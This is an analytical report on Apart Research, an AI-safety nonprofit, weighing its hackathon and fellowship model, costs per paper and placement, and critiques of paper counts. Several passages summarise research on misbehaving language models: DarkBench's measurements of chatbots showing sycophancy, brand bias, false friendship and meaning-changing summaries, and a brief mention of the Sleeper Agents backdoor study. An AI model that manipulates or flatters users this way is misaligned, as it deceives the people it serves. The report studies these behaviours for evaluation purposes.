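# Apart Research's impact metrics: papers and placements per dollar, and what critics say

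## What does Apart Research do, and what does it count?

Apart Research is a nonprofit in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Esben Kran co-founded it in 2022, and its staff work remotely. It is best known for its weekend research hackathons, which anyone can join. A small share of the teams go on to longer programmes, in which Apart helps them turn their weekend's work into a research paper. In November 2025, when it had about four full-time staff, Apart described its aim in a fundraising statement as converting technical talent into published AI safety researchers.

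Apart asks donors to judge it largely by the papers its participants publish and the jobs they move into. These jobs are usually called placements, a term Apart also uses for people who start an organisation. Papers and placements are countable proxies for what a donor presumably cares about, which is useful safety research that would not otherwise exist. A researcher who would have found the same job without Apart still counts as a placement, even though the field gains nothing. Judging the programme therefore requires some idea of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it.

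### From a weekend to a paper

Apart calls its hackathons Sprints. Each has a theme, and teams spend the weekend choosing a problem, running a small study and writing it up. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 had 17 physical sites across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, according to the Colombian organiser's account in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026). The Sprint of 11–13 December 2026 is on telling rogue AI agents apart from agents that people are steering. The submission form in Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) requires a short abstract and a PDF report, while code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional.

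Outside judges then score the reports. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned panel of more than 40 judges to assess novelty, impact, rigour and clarity at a biosecurity Sprint in April 2026. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight of the 234 entries to a September 2026 Sprint, with a suggested 20 to 30 minutes for each, including written feedback. He worried that his standard would shift between the first report and the last, and using checks he had built, he found that it dropped by three quarters of a level. He is only one judge, and several scores per report would reduce the effect of such drift. The scores still matter, though, because the hackathon report also serves as the application for Apart's next stage.

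That next stage is the Studio, which Apart added in late 2024. Before then, teams went straight from a Sprint to the Fellowship. In the Studio, teams first turn their submission into a polished blog post or similar write-up, due 13 to 15 days after the invitation according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. Those who continue then spend about four weeks on a formal research proposal, which can double as a grant application. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes the work as self-driven, with templates, weekly progress forms and feedback sessions on demand, and presents the proposal as optional because some people will not have the time.

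Teams with the most suitable proposals may join the Lab Fellowship, a part-time, remote programme of three to six months. Fellows are lead authors on their paper. Apart supplies a research project manager, computing resources and help with conference travel, but by default no stipend. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* reports a minimum commitment of ten hours a week, with more around submission deadlines, and a median of 4.3 years of professional experience among participants. Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships of around 16 weeks, in which an outside organisation defines the project and provides the mentors.

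According to the same guide to the fellowships, Apart usually invites the top 5–20% of Sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants advance to the Fellowship. Together, these rates imply that roughly 2–8% of Sprint projects reach the Fellowship. AI Safety México, which ran two sites for the June 2026 event, reported that Apart took one of its 19 submissions into the Fellowship, which is within that range. Apart defends this selectivity as deliberate, arguing that people who leave early still gain some research experience, while staff time goes to the most promising projects.

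The thousands of participants in Apart's headline numbers come from the Sprints, but Kran wrote in 2025 that most of Apart's labour went into the later stages.

### Three kinds of value

Apart groups its results under three headings. The first is career transitions, in which experienced engineers and scientists move into AI safety work with a publication as their credential. The second is the research itself, which Apart counts as valuable even when its authors stay in their old jobs. Most of it appears at machine-learning conferences, where workshop papers usually get a lighter review and face a lower bar than main-conference papers, which must pass full review.

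Apart also serves other organisations, which can commission a Sprint or a fellowship on a topic they care about without building their own programme. The best-documented case is a March 2024 hackathon with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Apart Research reported in late 2024 that the hackathon's 168 participants gave METR 230 ideas for new tests, 108 specifications and 28 working implementations, and that ten participants became fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, used another Sprint to inform a report on the risks of many AI agents acting together. The headline counts of papers and placements mostly leave out this kind of work, so a donor who looks only at those two totals will undervalue Apart to the extent that METR found the tests useful.

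### The counts

Apart has published running totals in funding proposals, in event listings and on its own website. A dash means that the statement from that date didn't include that total.

| Date | Sprints | Participants | Projects or reports | Fellows | Papers | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 3 accepted | 2 expected |
| Late 2024 | 20+ | 2,100+ | 350+ | 70+ (in 2024) | 13 | – |
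| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | – | 105 | 22 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 |
| About January 2026 | 55 "events" | 6,000+ | – | – | 22 | – |
| October 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 100+ | 60+ "publications" | – |

Participant numbers rise in every row, while other totals stay the same. Apart Research reported 22 peer-reviewed papers and 105 fellows in its mid-2025 appeal and again in November. It still reported 22 papers on an event listing around January 2026, although it had added about 2,500 participants by then.

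The papers total appeared flat because it was out of date. In its November 2025 statement, Apart listed newer work under a separate heading for progress since June: one main-conference paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, four NeurIPS workshop papers from its teams, and another acceptance for a project that grew out of a hackathon. Adding these would have brought the total to about 28. Apart also listed at least four NeurIPS papers by alumni, and whether those belong in its count is a matter of judgement.

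The evidence about fellows is more mixed. Apart had put 40 people through the Studio by mid-2025 and 45 by November, so very few people were still coming through and a flat total is believable. But Apart mentioned a hackathon project that was "now in Fellowship", which suggests at least a few people had joined since the last count.

The figure of 485 reports was probably out of date too. The ratio of participants to projects was about six in both 2024 statements, above ten in November 2025, and about five by October 2026. That pattern makes sense if Apart updated the participant count in 2025 but not the project count, which would also help explain the increase from 485 to more than 1,700 projects in eleven months. Three of the Sprints in that period, in January, June and September 2026, received 520 submissions in total.

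The newest numbers, from Apart Research's *About* page as of October 2026, are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Apart now counts "publications in AI safety" instead of "peer-reviewed" papers. This broader category could include preprints and reports, so the increase from 22 to more than 60 may partly reflect the change of definition. The page's six headline figures do not include placements, which stood at 30 in November 2025. That count may have been too low. Apart said in 2025 that it had tracked people at its local sites only loosely, and that organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had reported career moves it had not recorded.

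"Participant" is an imprecise unit too. For the September 2026 Sprint, Schipper reports 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. AI Safety México had 106 registrations and 65 attendees. In Bogotá, 179 people applied, the organiser accepted around 60, 33 came on the Friday and 25 of them submitted a report. Apart doesn't define the term in its totals, so its 8,700 participants could be people who registered or people who did some research, and those counts could easily differ by a factor of two. It is also unclear how Apart counts someone who enters several Sprints.

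### What participants report

Apart has surveyed Sprint participants since its early events. In its early-2024 proposal, Apart reported an average shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety, by participants' own estimate. The average likelihood of recommending the event was 8.6 out of 10, and 80% of respondents judged the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. By late 2024 the recommendation score was 8.9. The same proposal reported a lower average, 5.7 out of 10, for how far the event had influenced participants' decision to pursue a career in AI safety.

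These answers are decent evidence that people enjoy Sprints and think the time well spent, but much weaker evidence about careers. An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone became slightly keener, or that one person in ten went from near-indifference to near-certainty while the rest did not move. The second would be worth far more to a donor, but the average cannot distinguish between them. People also fill in such forms while the weekend is fresh in their minds, and stating an intention is easier than acting on it.

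Another difficulty is that the people who answered the Bogotá survey were probably the more enthusiastic half of those who attended. Of the 33 people who turned up on the first day, only 24 were still working on the Sunday, and 16 answered the survey. Fourteen of the 16 said they were now trying to move into AI safety, and the average recommendation score was 9.3. The organiser advises taking the career figure "with a pinch of salt".

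The surveys have no comparison group of similar people who did not take part, whose later careers could be compared with those of participants. Such a group is hard to find because Apart normally turns nobody away from a Sprint. In early 2024, a prospective funder asked Apart how anyone could know that a fellow who found a research post would not have found something equally good alone. Apart replied that a first-author paper is close to a necessity for a research career, and that its fellows were unlikely to produce one as quickly by themselves. It conceded that evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by" and rested on what fellows believed.

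### The 2025 appeal

Evidence of Apart's impact became urgent in mid-2025, when its funding was about to run out. Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months, and it appealed on Manifund, a charitable fundraising website, for $954,800 to cover the next twelve. It warned that its work would stop in June without new money. A minimum of $238,700 would keep research and events going for three months, while $120,000 would preserve little more than its position in the field, with cuts to staff and every programme.

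Salaries for eight full-time staff made up $691,200 of the budget. Because so much of the money went to staff, the cost per paper or placement depends heavily on whether salaries are included. A fully loaded cost is total spending, including overheads, divided by the number of outcomes, while a marginal cost is the extra spending needed for one more participant, event or paper.

A donor on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who fund this kind of work, asked how Apart had ended up short of funding. Kran, replying for Apart Research, said the immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks. Apart had been confident of getting the grant because it had outperformed its previous one. According to Kran, the application had the second-highest rating among those its investigator at the fund handled, but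 the fund rejected it because the request was large and the fund was short of money. Kran also described limited engagement from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, and admitted to planning Apart's growth on the assumption that its funding trend from 2022 to 2024 would continue, which it did not.

If the applicant's account is right, the rejection is weak evidence of the quality of Apart's work. Open Philanthropy's reluctance is harder to interpret, because Kran attributed it to bad luck with the depth of the reviews and to missed chances to answer the foundation's doubts, but didn't say what those doubts were.

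Kran also wrote that the team had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered, and had given them too little weight in its applications. This presumably refers to the short forms that grantmakers use, since Apart's public proposals of 2024 were already full of testimonials. Apart acted on the lesson by featuring personal stories in the campaign and including a section of named success stories in its November 2025 statement. Such stories can show how a programme changed one person's path, which totals cannot, but they come from the people for whom things went well.

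Apart survived, but by November its staff had fallen to about four, from the eight in the appeal's budget. During the campaign it had announced that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, with the task of finding a successor, while also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, previously a research engineer at Apart, now runs Apart, and in October 2026 its website again listed eight team members, though in different jobs. Five are research scientists or engineers, most of them in a new division that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems, while one person coordinates the Sprints and another leads the Fellowship. Because Apart's publications and payroll now cover in-house research as well as training, dividing payroll by the number of publications no longer gives the cost of a fellow's paper.

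## What does a paper or a placement cost?

Apart has quoted prices for its work since 2023, usually by telling donors what a gift of a given size would pay for. In its 2023 request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart sought $50,000 to run five hackathons, including $35,000 for the manager's pay. In late 2024, it quoted the "direct costs" of a paper and of a fellow. In its mid-2025 appeal, it offered four peer-reviewed papers for $100,000, three Sprints for $50,000, one fellow for $5,000 and three hackathon participants for $200. In its most recent list, published in November 2025, it quoted about $1,000 for a Studio participant, $5,000 for a fellow and $12,500 for a hackathon of 300 or more people.

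The table converts these offers into unit prices. A dash means that Apart did not quote one.

| Date | Sprint | Sprint participant | Studio participant | Fellow | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Late 2024 | $2,000–12,000 | from $30 | – | $3,303 | $7,266 |
| Mid-2025 | $16,700 | $67 | – | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| November 2025 | $12,500 | $42 or less | $1,000 | $5,000 | – |

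Apart's price per paper more than tripled within about half a year, while its price per fellow rose by half. Papers are unlikely to have become so much harder to produce, so Apart probably changed what the price included. The older price of $7,266 per paper covered computing, conference travel and staff support, with an adjustment for teams that never publish. That is hard to reconcile with the price of $3,303 per fellow in the same proposal. Apart had about 70 fellows on 25 projects in 2024, or 2.8 per project, so the fellows on each project would cost over $9,000, before any allowance for failures. A single conference trip cost about $2,000, according to Apart, which would leave little of the $7,266 for months of supervision. The later prices are therefore a better basis for calculation.

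### From fellows to papers

In November 2025, Apart told donors that about $5,000 would let it help a Fellowship participant turn a proposal into a conference paper. Apart's totals at the time were 105 fellows and 22 papers, or about 4.8 fellows per paper. At $5,000 per fellow, a paper therefore costs about $23,900, close to the $25,000 Apart had quoted a few months earlier.

A paper takes almost five fellows because fellows work in teams and some teams have not published. If teams averaged 2.8 members throughout, as in 2024, then the 105 fellows formed about 37 teams, and roughly 60% of those teams produced a paper. The cost is then about $14,000 per team, but almost $24,000 per published paper because some projects were unsuccessful or are unfinished.

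This price depends heavily on what counts as a paper. Adding the newer acceptances that Apart listed separately in November 2025 brings the total to about 28 papers and lowers the price to under $19,000. With the 60 "publications" and 100 fellows that Apart reported in October 2026, it would be about $8,300, even if nothing had become cheaper. Six of the 13 papers in late 2024 were main-conference papers. If that share held, counting only those would raise the price to about $52,000 each.

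The $5,000 also leaves out the cost of finding each fellow. About 40% of Studio participants advance, so each fellow requires about $2,500 of Studio spending. A $12,500 Sprint with 300 people might yield 50 projects, of which one to four reach the Fellowship at Apart's usual selection rates. That adds $1,100 to $4,500 per fellow. With both stages included, a fellow costs $8,600 to $12,000 and a paper $41,000 to $57,000. This estimate is harsh on the Sprints because it assumes their only value is as a filter for the Fellowship.

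The cost per paper is highest if Apart's whole budget is charged to papers. Dividing the mid-2025 budget of $954,800 by the target of 10 to 15 peer-reviewed papers gives $64,000 to $95,000 each. At Apart's own prices, those papers would cost $250,000 to $375,000, at $25,000 each, and a Sprint every month would add $200,000. That leaves $380,000 to $505,000 for everything else, including the Studio, management and fundraising, so the $25,000 price seems to exclude much of the cost of running the organisation.

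### From fellows to placements

The same method gives a cost of $17,500 per placement. That is $525,000 for 105 fellows, at $5,000 each, divided by the 30 placements Apart reported in November 2025.

This calculation assumes that every fellow since 2023 cost $5,000, although Apart based that price on its latest cohorts and had quoted a third less in 2024. It also assumes that every placement came through the Fellowship, which is doubtful. Chandler Smith, one of Apart's success stories, became a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Apart described him as a hackathon participant. If ten of the 30 placements had come straight from Sprints, the Fellowship's 20 would have cost $26,250 each.

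### Total spending

Calculating the full cost of a paper or placement, including overhead, requires Apart's total spending since 2022, which its public proposals and appeals do not give. Apart gets its nonprofit status and accounting through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, so its spending may appear only as part of Ashgro's accounts.

The money Apart has raised gives a rough estimate of its spending. Open Philanthropy made two early grants totalling $130,050. Apart then reported raising over $500,000 in the twelve months to late 2024 and about $680,000 in the twelve months to mid-2025. It said the $680,000 came from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The two periods overlap by about five months, so if the money came in evenly, Apart raised about $970,000 across them. The early grants bring the total to about $1.1 million. Apart had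 almost run out of money by June 2025, so it had presumably spent nearly all of this.

By then it had 22 papers and 26 placements. The $1.1 million comes to $50,000 per paper if all of it is charged to papers, or $42,000 per placement if all of it is charged to placements. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because the total leaves out smaller early grants and money that funders gave for specific projects. The early grants are unlikely to change the figures much, since Apart Research had only two full-time staff for much of 2023.

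### Why the two prices cannot both be right

A donor who accepted both of those prices would conclude that Apart had produced papers and placements costing $2.2 million, twice what it spent. The figures of $23,900 per paper and $17,500 per placement have the same flaw, because both count the same $525,000.

Accountants would call the cost of supervision a joint cost, because the same months of work produce a paper and prepare its author for a job. Any split between papers and placements, such as half and half, is therefore arbitrary, and timesheets would not change that. If Apart published how its staff divide their hours, one could at least separate the cost of the Sprints from that of the Fellowship. At present there is only Kran's general remark, in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, that the later stages take most of the labour.

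Pricing Apart's outputs together makes more sense than pricing each one separately. On the $1.1 million estimate, each $100,000 paid for about two papers, two or three placements, ten fellowships and four Sprints with some 320 participants. The appeal offered four papers for the same amount and did not mention the other outputs. A donor can then judge whether the full set is worth $100,000 without deciding which part the money bought. For a donor who cares only about papers, the cost is still the full $50,000 per paper, because donors cannot fund papers separately.

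### Do larger cohorts make it cheaper?

Apart argues that an additional donation achieves more than its averages suggest. In November 2025, it wrote that the cost of adding someone to an existing cohort was "significantly lower" because its platform and processes were already in place. It also said a hackathon could take two or three times as many people with little extra investment. If the total cost stayed at $12,500, an event would cost about $42 per person with 300 participants and $14 with 900.

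For Sprints, the record supports this. The 2023 request works out to about $144 per participant, based on the first 13 events, which drew just over 900 people. By mid-2025 Sprints still averaged only 83 participants, so the $67 per participant that Apart then quoted required an event about three times as large, as its recent ones have been. Open Philanthropy's grants also suggest falling costs. The early grants came to $32,500 per hackathon. In January 2025 it gave Apart Research $161,280 for monthly hackathons, or about $13,400 each if the grant covered a year.

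Judging does get more expensive as events grow. At the pace suggested to Schipper, scoring each of the September 2026 Sprint's 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours. Apart Research budgeted about $50 an hour for outside mentors in early 2024, and at that rate the judges' time would be worth $3,900 to $5,900. If the judges are volunteers, Apart's costs barely rise, but it has to find more judges.

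The Fellowship is a harder case because each team needs a project manager's attention. Apart said in November 2025 that it was operating at capacity and could not take all the qualified applicants. It asked for about $90,000 to hire another research project manager, and only after that hire would the next fellow be cheap to add. At $5,000 per fellow, Apart would have to add 18 fellows a year to keep the new manager from raising the average cost, and more once travel is included. This looks achievable, given that Apart had 35 fellows in the third quarter of 2024 with one research project manager on a staff of eight. But the price per fellow has not fallen yet. It was $5,000 in both mid-2025 and November.

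### Costs that someone else pays

Apart's prices cover only its own spending, but several of the resources behind a paper come from elsewhere. Computing is the largest donation with a stated value. In November 2025, Apart said that partners provided over $5,000 in free computing per fellow, over $1,000 per Studio participant and $400 per hackathon team. Including this computing at face value would double the cost per fellow to $10,000 and the cost per paper to almost $48,000. For a Sprint with 50 teams, the credits would be worth $20,000, more than the event itself costs.

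The face value of donated cloud credits is probably higher than their real cost, because a cloud company with spare capacity may give up very little by donating them, and teams may not use them all. A donor to Apart can reasonably treat the computing as free, but it is free for the field as a whole only if other safety researchers would not otherwise have received it.

Fellows' time is worth even more. They commit to at least ten hours a week, which adds up to roughly 130 to 260 hours each over the programme. With 4.8 fellows per paper, that is 620 to 1,240 hours of unpaid work, worth $31,000 to $62,000 at the same $50 an hour. This is more than Apart's own price for the paper. Many fellows are experienced professionals whose market rate would be higher, but they also gain skills and a publication, so not all of their time should be counted as a loss.

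Other grants can also cover costs that Apart's figures leave out. In late 2024, Apart said that its direct cost per fellow could be "close to zero" if it helped fellows win their own research grants. That would save Apart's donors money, but the fellows' funders would pay instead, and a foundation that funded both Apart and a fellow's project would save nothing.

### Two local events in 2026

A hackathon's local sites can look inexpensive when someone else covers the central work. For the June 2026 hackathon, the Bogotá organiser spent about $3,430, with $3,030 coming from Apart and the rest from AI Safety Colombia. Seven meals and snacks cost $1,594, and a rented house, where people from other cities also stayed, cost $528. The remainder went mainly on equipment, travel, AI tools and advertising. The total comes to $104 for each of the 33 people who attended and about $310 for each of the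 11 reports.

AI Safety México spent 38,728 pesos (roughly $2,300) on its two sites, or about $35 for each of the 65 attendees and $120 for each of the 19 reports. Universities and government partners provided the venues for free, but this explains only a small part of the difference from Bogotá, where the house cost $16 per person and food alone cost $48.

Both sets of accounts leave out the prizes, the platform and the central judging, which Apart covered and which would be expensive for a local group to replace. Renan Araujo, who ran a site for about 30 people in Brazil in 2023, wrote that preparing good questions and finding speakers and mentors would have been too much work without Apart. The $12,500 Apart had quoted for a hackathon may leave out the cost of the local sites. If Apart gave all 17 sites the same amount as Bogotá, the grants alone would total over $51,000, four times the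 quoted price.

These costs also exclude the organisers' labour. The Bogotá organiser had a full-time job, prepared the event on nights and weekends over six weeks, and said organiser time was the main limit on doing more. If the work took 70 hours, valuing it at $50 an hour would double the event's cost. The Mexico event took about three months to prepare and relied on six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six other helpers. That is 42 people, almost all apparently unpaid, for 65 attendees.

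Mexico's event cost less per attendee than Bogotá's but more per highly ranked report. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports ranked in the top fifth of the 216 submissions worldwide, compared with one of Mexico's 19, so each top-fifth report cost about $570 in Bogotá and $2,300 in Mexico. But Bogotá could choose its participants from 179 applicants, and with so few reports, a couple of different scores would change the comparison considerably.

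## Do published papers show that the research is valuable?

Cost per paper is a useful measure only if the papers are valuable. Apart's total of 22 papers is weak evidence of their value, because a workshop poster and a talk at a leading conference each count as one.

### What the total contains

In November 2025, Apart Research reported 22 peer-reviewed publications. It did not say how many were main-conference papers, but referred readers to a spreadsheet for details. The number should be between seven and 15, because six of the 13 papers it had reported by late 2024 were main-conference papers, and at least one more followed in early 2025. The newer acceptances, at NeurIPS 2025, were mostly for workshops.

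Apart has also used the labels loosely. In its early-2024 proposal, it credited its fellows with "3 conference papers", but elsewhere in the proposal it described three papers as being at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and in the workshop tracks of NeurIPS and ICLR. Probably only one of the three was strictly a conference paper. Other institutions routinely separate main-track papers from workshop papers. When MCML (2025), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, announced its 52 papers at ICLR 2025, it listed 35 as main-track and 17 as workshop papers.

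Some workshop papers also involve much less research than others. Apart said in November 2025 that many recent Studio proposals had gone straight into NeurIPS workshops as papers. A proposal mostly describes work a team hopes to do, while a Fellowship paper reports results.

The most prestigious acceptance is *DarkBench* by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, lists it as an oral, meaning it was given a speaking slot. ICLR's fact sheet (2025) reports 213 orals, 3,704 accepted papers and 11,603 submissions, so orals were 5.8% of accepted papers and 1.8% of submissions. Apart wrongly told donors that the paper was in the "top 1.8% of accepted papers". It also called the oral an "Oral Award", but ICLR gives its paper awards separately. An oral is still a rare distinction.

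It is also not always clear whose work the papers represent. Kran, the first author of *DarkBench*, co-founded Apart. A mirror of Apart's website lists 13 papers up to November 2024, including *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known study of hidden backdoors in language models. Anthropic led that study and Apart was one of several collaborating organisations, so the study's influence is poor evidence of what a hackathon and a fellowship can produce.

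### DarkBench and its users

Dark patterns are design tricks that push people into doing something they did not intend, often for the designer's profit. Kran and colleagues looked for six kinds of behaviour in chatbots:

- favouring the developer's own products (brand bias)
- fostering a false friendship to keep the user coming back (user retention)
- reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly (sycophancy)
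- posing as a person (anthropomorphisation)
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it (sneaking)

The team wrote example prompts by hand, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results, which left 660 prompts. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from five companies. Three of the same 14 models then judged all 9,240 responses. On average, 48% of responses showed the dark pattern the prompt was meant to provoke. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%.

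Because the prompts were adversarial, these rates do not describe ordinary conversations. The team also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbot products. Google's Gemini, one of the three judges, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's models. Kran and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but their abstract goes further than the evidence in calling some models "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. The experiment measured what models wrote, and a model could pick up such a preference from its training data without anyone intending it.

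Two outside teams have since built on DarkBench. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), which appeared at ICML 2026, examines whether steering a model towards one goal, such as fewer false statements, damages its behaviour elsewhere. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. The team used five of DarkBench's six categories to test for such damage. The largest effects, a deterioration of up to 76%, were in a group of social behaviours that the team measured entirely with DarkBench prompts. One of the paper's main findings therefore depends on Apart's work, including its method of having a language model score the answers.

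*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and tested nearly 40 mostly newer models. It criticised the original for missing some forms of manipulation, such as exploiting a user's admitted ignorance, and for not covering reasoning models or differences between languages. User retention was again very common, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, compared with 77% in the original study. But anthropomorphisation was only 2–4%, compared with 35%. The two studies used different prompts and models, so the drop may not mean that chatbots have improved.

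This use of the benchmark is better evidence of value than the paper's acceptance. Reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to present, and they lose nothing by being generous. Siu and colleagues had many benchmarks to choose from and used their own time and computing on this one. Still, both follow-up papers are research about models. A donor who wants less risk would also want to see a developer change how it trains a model, or a regulator adopt a better test.

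Apart claims some influence of this kind. It says that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office have used its work, and that *DarkBench* led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to give technical assistance on testing for manipulation. The Office could confirm the invitation. The broader claim is harder to assess because Apart does not say in that statement which work each body used or what for. The relevance of a chatbot's tendency to praise its maker's products to catastrophic risk is also debatable, although deception and manipulation by more capable systems are a common concern in AI safety.

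### A critique of Meta's security tests

Apart's other main example is a workshop poster, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues. It identifies three problems with the part of Meta's CyberSecEval tests that checks how often language models write insecure code.

Meta's detector searches code for known insecure patterns, but one of the rule libraries it uses covers only 5% of the industry standard, in half as many languages. In one set of tests, 23.5% of the prompts explicitly referred to insecure practices. One told the model to use a function called rand(), which the detector then flagged as insecure. When the team removed such prompts, models' scores rose by 8.3–13.1%. In the other set, models had to complete existing code, and many samples contained comments that mentioned insecure practices. Removing the comments raised scores by 12.2–22.2%.

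The flawed prompts made models look less secure than they were, while a detector with poor coverage could miss insecure code and make them look more secure. Both errors matter to anyone relying on the original scores. Apart says it presented the critique to Meta's team at a conference, and that the work helped its staff get invited to speak on a panel at an EU AI Office workshop on evaluations. It does not say whether Meta changed the tests, which would be the most direct evidence of value. Still, counting only main-conference papers would exclude a workshop paper that corrects a major developer's test, even though such a paper could easily be worth more than a main-conference paper nobody uses.

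### What a citation shows

In 2025, Kran published a list of nearly 60 organisations, not counting most universities, whose researchers had cited Apart's work. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as the video game company Ubisoft, the drug-discovery company Oncodesign Precision Medicine and the Space Telescope Science Institute. Meta appears three times under different names and Alibaba twice. Apart probably compiled the list automatically from the affiliations on citing papers.

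The list shows that people outside Apart's circle have come across its research. Seven of the 13 papers on the mirrored website are about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and these methods can be useful to people with no interest in safety. But for a donor concerned with AI risk, a citation from a games company is worth little. Even a citation from Anthropic may be a single mention by one employee, and the list doesn't give the number of citations per organisation.

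Many citations are also only background. In *DarkBench*, Kran and colleagues cite the CyberSecEval critique among five works on models that deceive people or cheat on benchmarks by training on them, though the critique's main findings are about misleading prompts and a weak detector. Both papers are also from Apart. In a citation count, this passing mention counts the same as the experiments of Siu and colleagues.

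### The case against counting papers

Most objections to paper counts are about AI safety programmes in general, not Apart. One came from Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers join research projects. A critic had pointed out that the camp's list included only two papers from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. Ellen replied that most of the groundbreaking safety research people now value did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and that the camp did not aim for prestigious venues.

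Ellen's argument has some merit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's self-published writings with bringing them into the field. But the argument works better as a defence of programmes with few papers than as a criticism of those with many. It shows that valuable research can lack peer review, but peer-reviewed research may still usually be valuable.

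John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more worried about which problems people choose. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two new researchers who join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob picks an easier problem and soon has small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, and funders keep supporting him because they can easily see that progress, but not whether it helps humanity survive. Wentworth argues that when this happens across the field, it selects for easy problems, whether or not they matter.

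Apart's programme seems especially exposed to this effect. Apart describes its approach as "rigorous output-based filtering", and it first filters teams by what they can produce in 48 hours. A team that spends the weekend learning why a hard problem is hard may have little to submit. Fellowship teams then have to produce a publishable paper, which gives them another reason to avoid Alice's problem. Judges could partly correct for this by rewarding well-explained failures.

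Wentworth assumes that most safety researchers are working on the wrong problems, and many of them would disagree. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He suggests, among other things, recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. Apart tries to attract experienced scientists and held a hackathon on physics and AI safety in 2025, so its recruitment fits his advice better than its deadlines do.

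Research can also succeed by every academic standard and leave the risk unchanged. If every developer used DarkBench and eliminated all six patterns, chatbots would be more honest with their customers, but a future system might still be dangerous for reasons that none of the 660 prompts test. The paper would have citations, users and funding, so its authors might not notice that anything was missing.

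Most of the value may also come from one or two papers, but a count gives every paper equal weight. If *DarkBench* accounts for half the value of Apart's research, losing it would halve that value but reduce the number of papers only from 22 to 21. Apart could then lower its cost per paper by publishing more workshop papers while becoming less useful. In that case, a donor would learn little from the average cost per paper and more from reading the best three or four papers.

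### What peer review is good for

The critic who argued with Ellen defended peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and of a minimum quality. That check matters more for Apart than for an established laboratory because Apart's fellows are often new to the field, some work in areas with few experienced mentors, and Apart, unlike conference reviewers, has an interest in presenting their work favourably. Going to a conference also lets newcomers meet experienced researchers.

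Peer review is less suited to screening out poor research topics, which Apart also uses it for. In its early-2024 proposal, Apart listed a lack of "research taste" as a possible cause of failure, meaning that its projects might be on unimportant or even harmful topics. Its remedies included outside advisers and peer review. Advisers can help with this, but machine-learning reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is sound and interesting to their field, so they can rightly accept a careful study of an unimportant safety problem.

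Publishing in ordinary academic venues may also make the field less insular. Much AI safety research comes from a small community in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, whose members often share funders, offices and friends. Transformer describes the risk of groupthink and reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Apart's participants are spread around the world and submit to those venues, so their work gets some scrutiny from outsiders. But these venues are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI.

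Apart's main argument for publishing is that papers are credentials that help people get jobs. A paper can help its author get hired even when its findings aren't useful, so this argument is a reason to count jobs, but it doesn't make papers a better measure of research value.

Ellen suggested using papers more modestly, as a "sanity check" after the fact. If a programme's papers, grants and jobs all declined from one year to the next, its organisers should worry. The check works best when nobody is aiming for papers, because any that appear are then a by-product of good research. Apart sets targets for papers and advertises the total to donors, so its count partly reflects how hard it tries to publish, though a sudden fall would still be informative.

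### More papers, and more help from AI

Acceptances have also become much more common. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025, up from 2,260 the year before. ICML accepted about 3,300 in 2025 and more than 6,500 in 2026, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2025 Papers & Highlights* (2025) and *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026).

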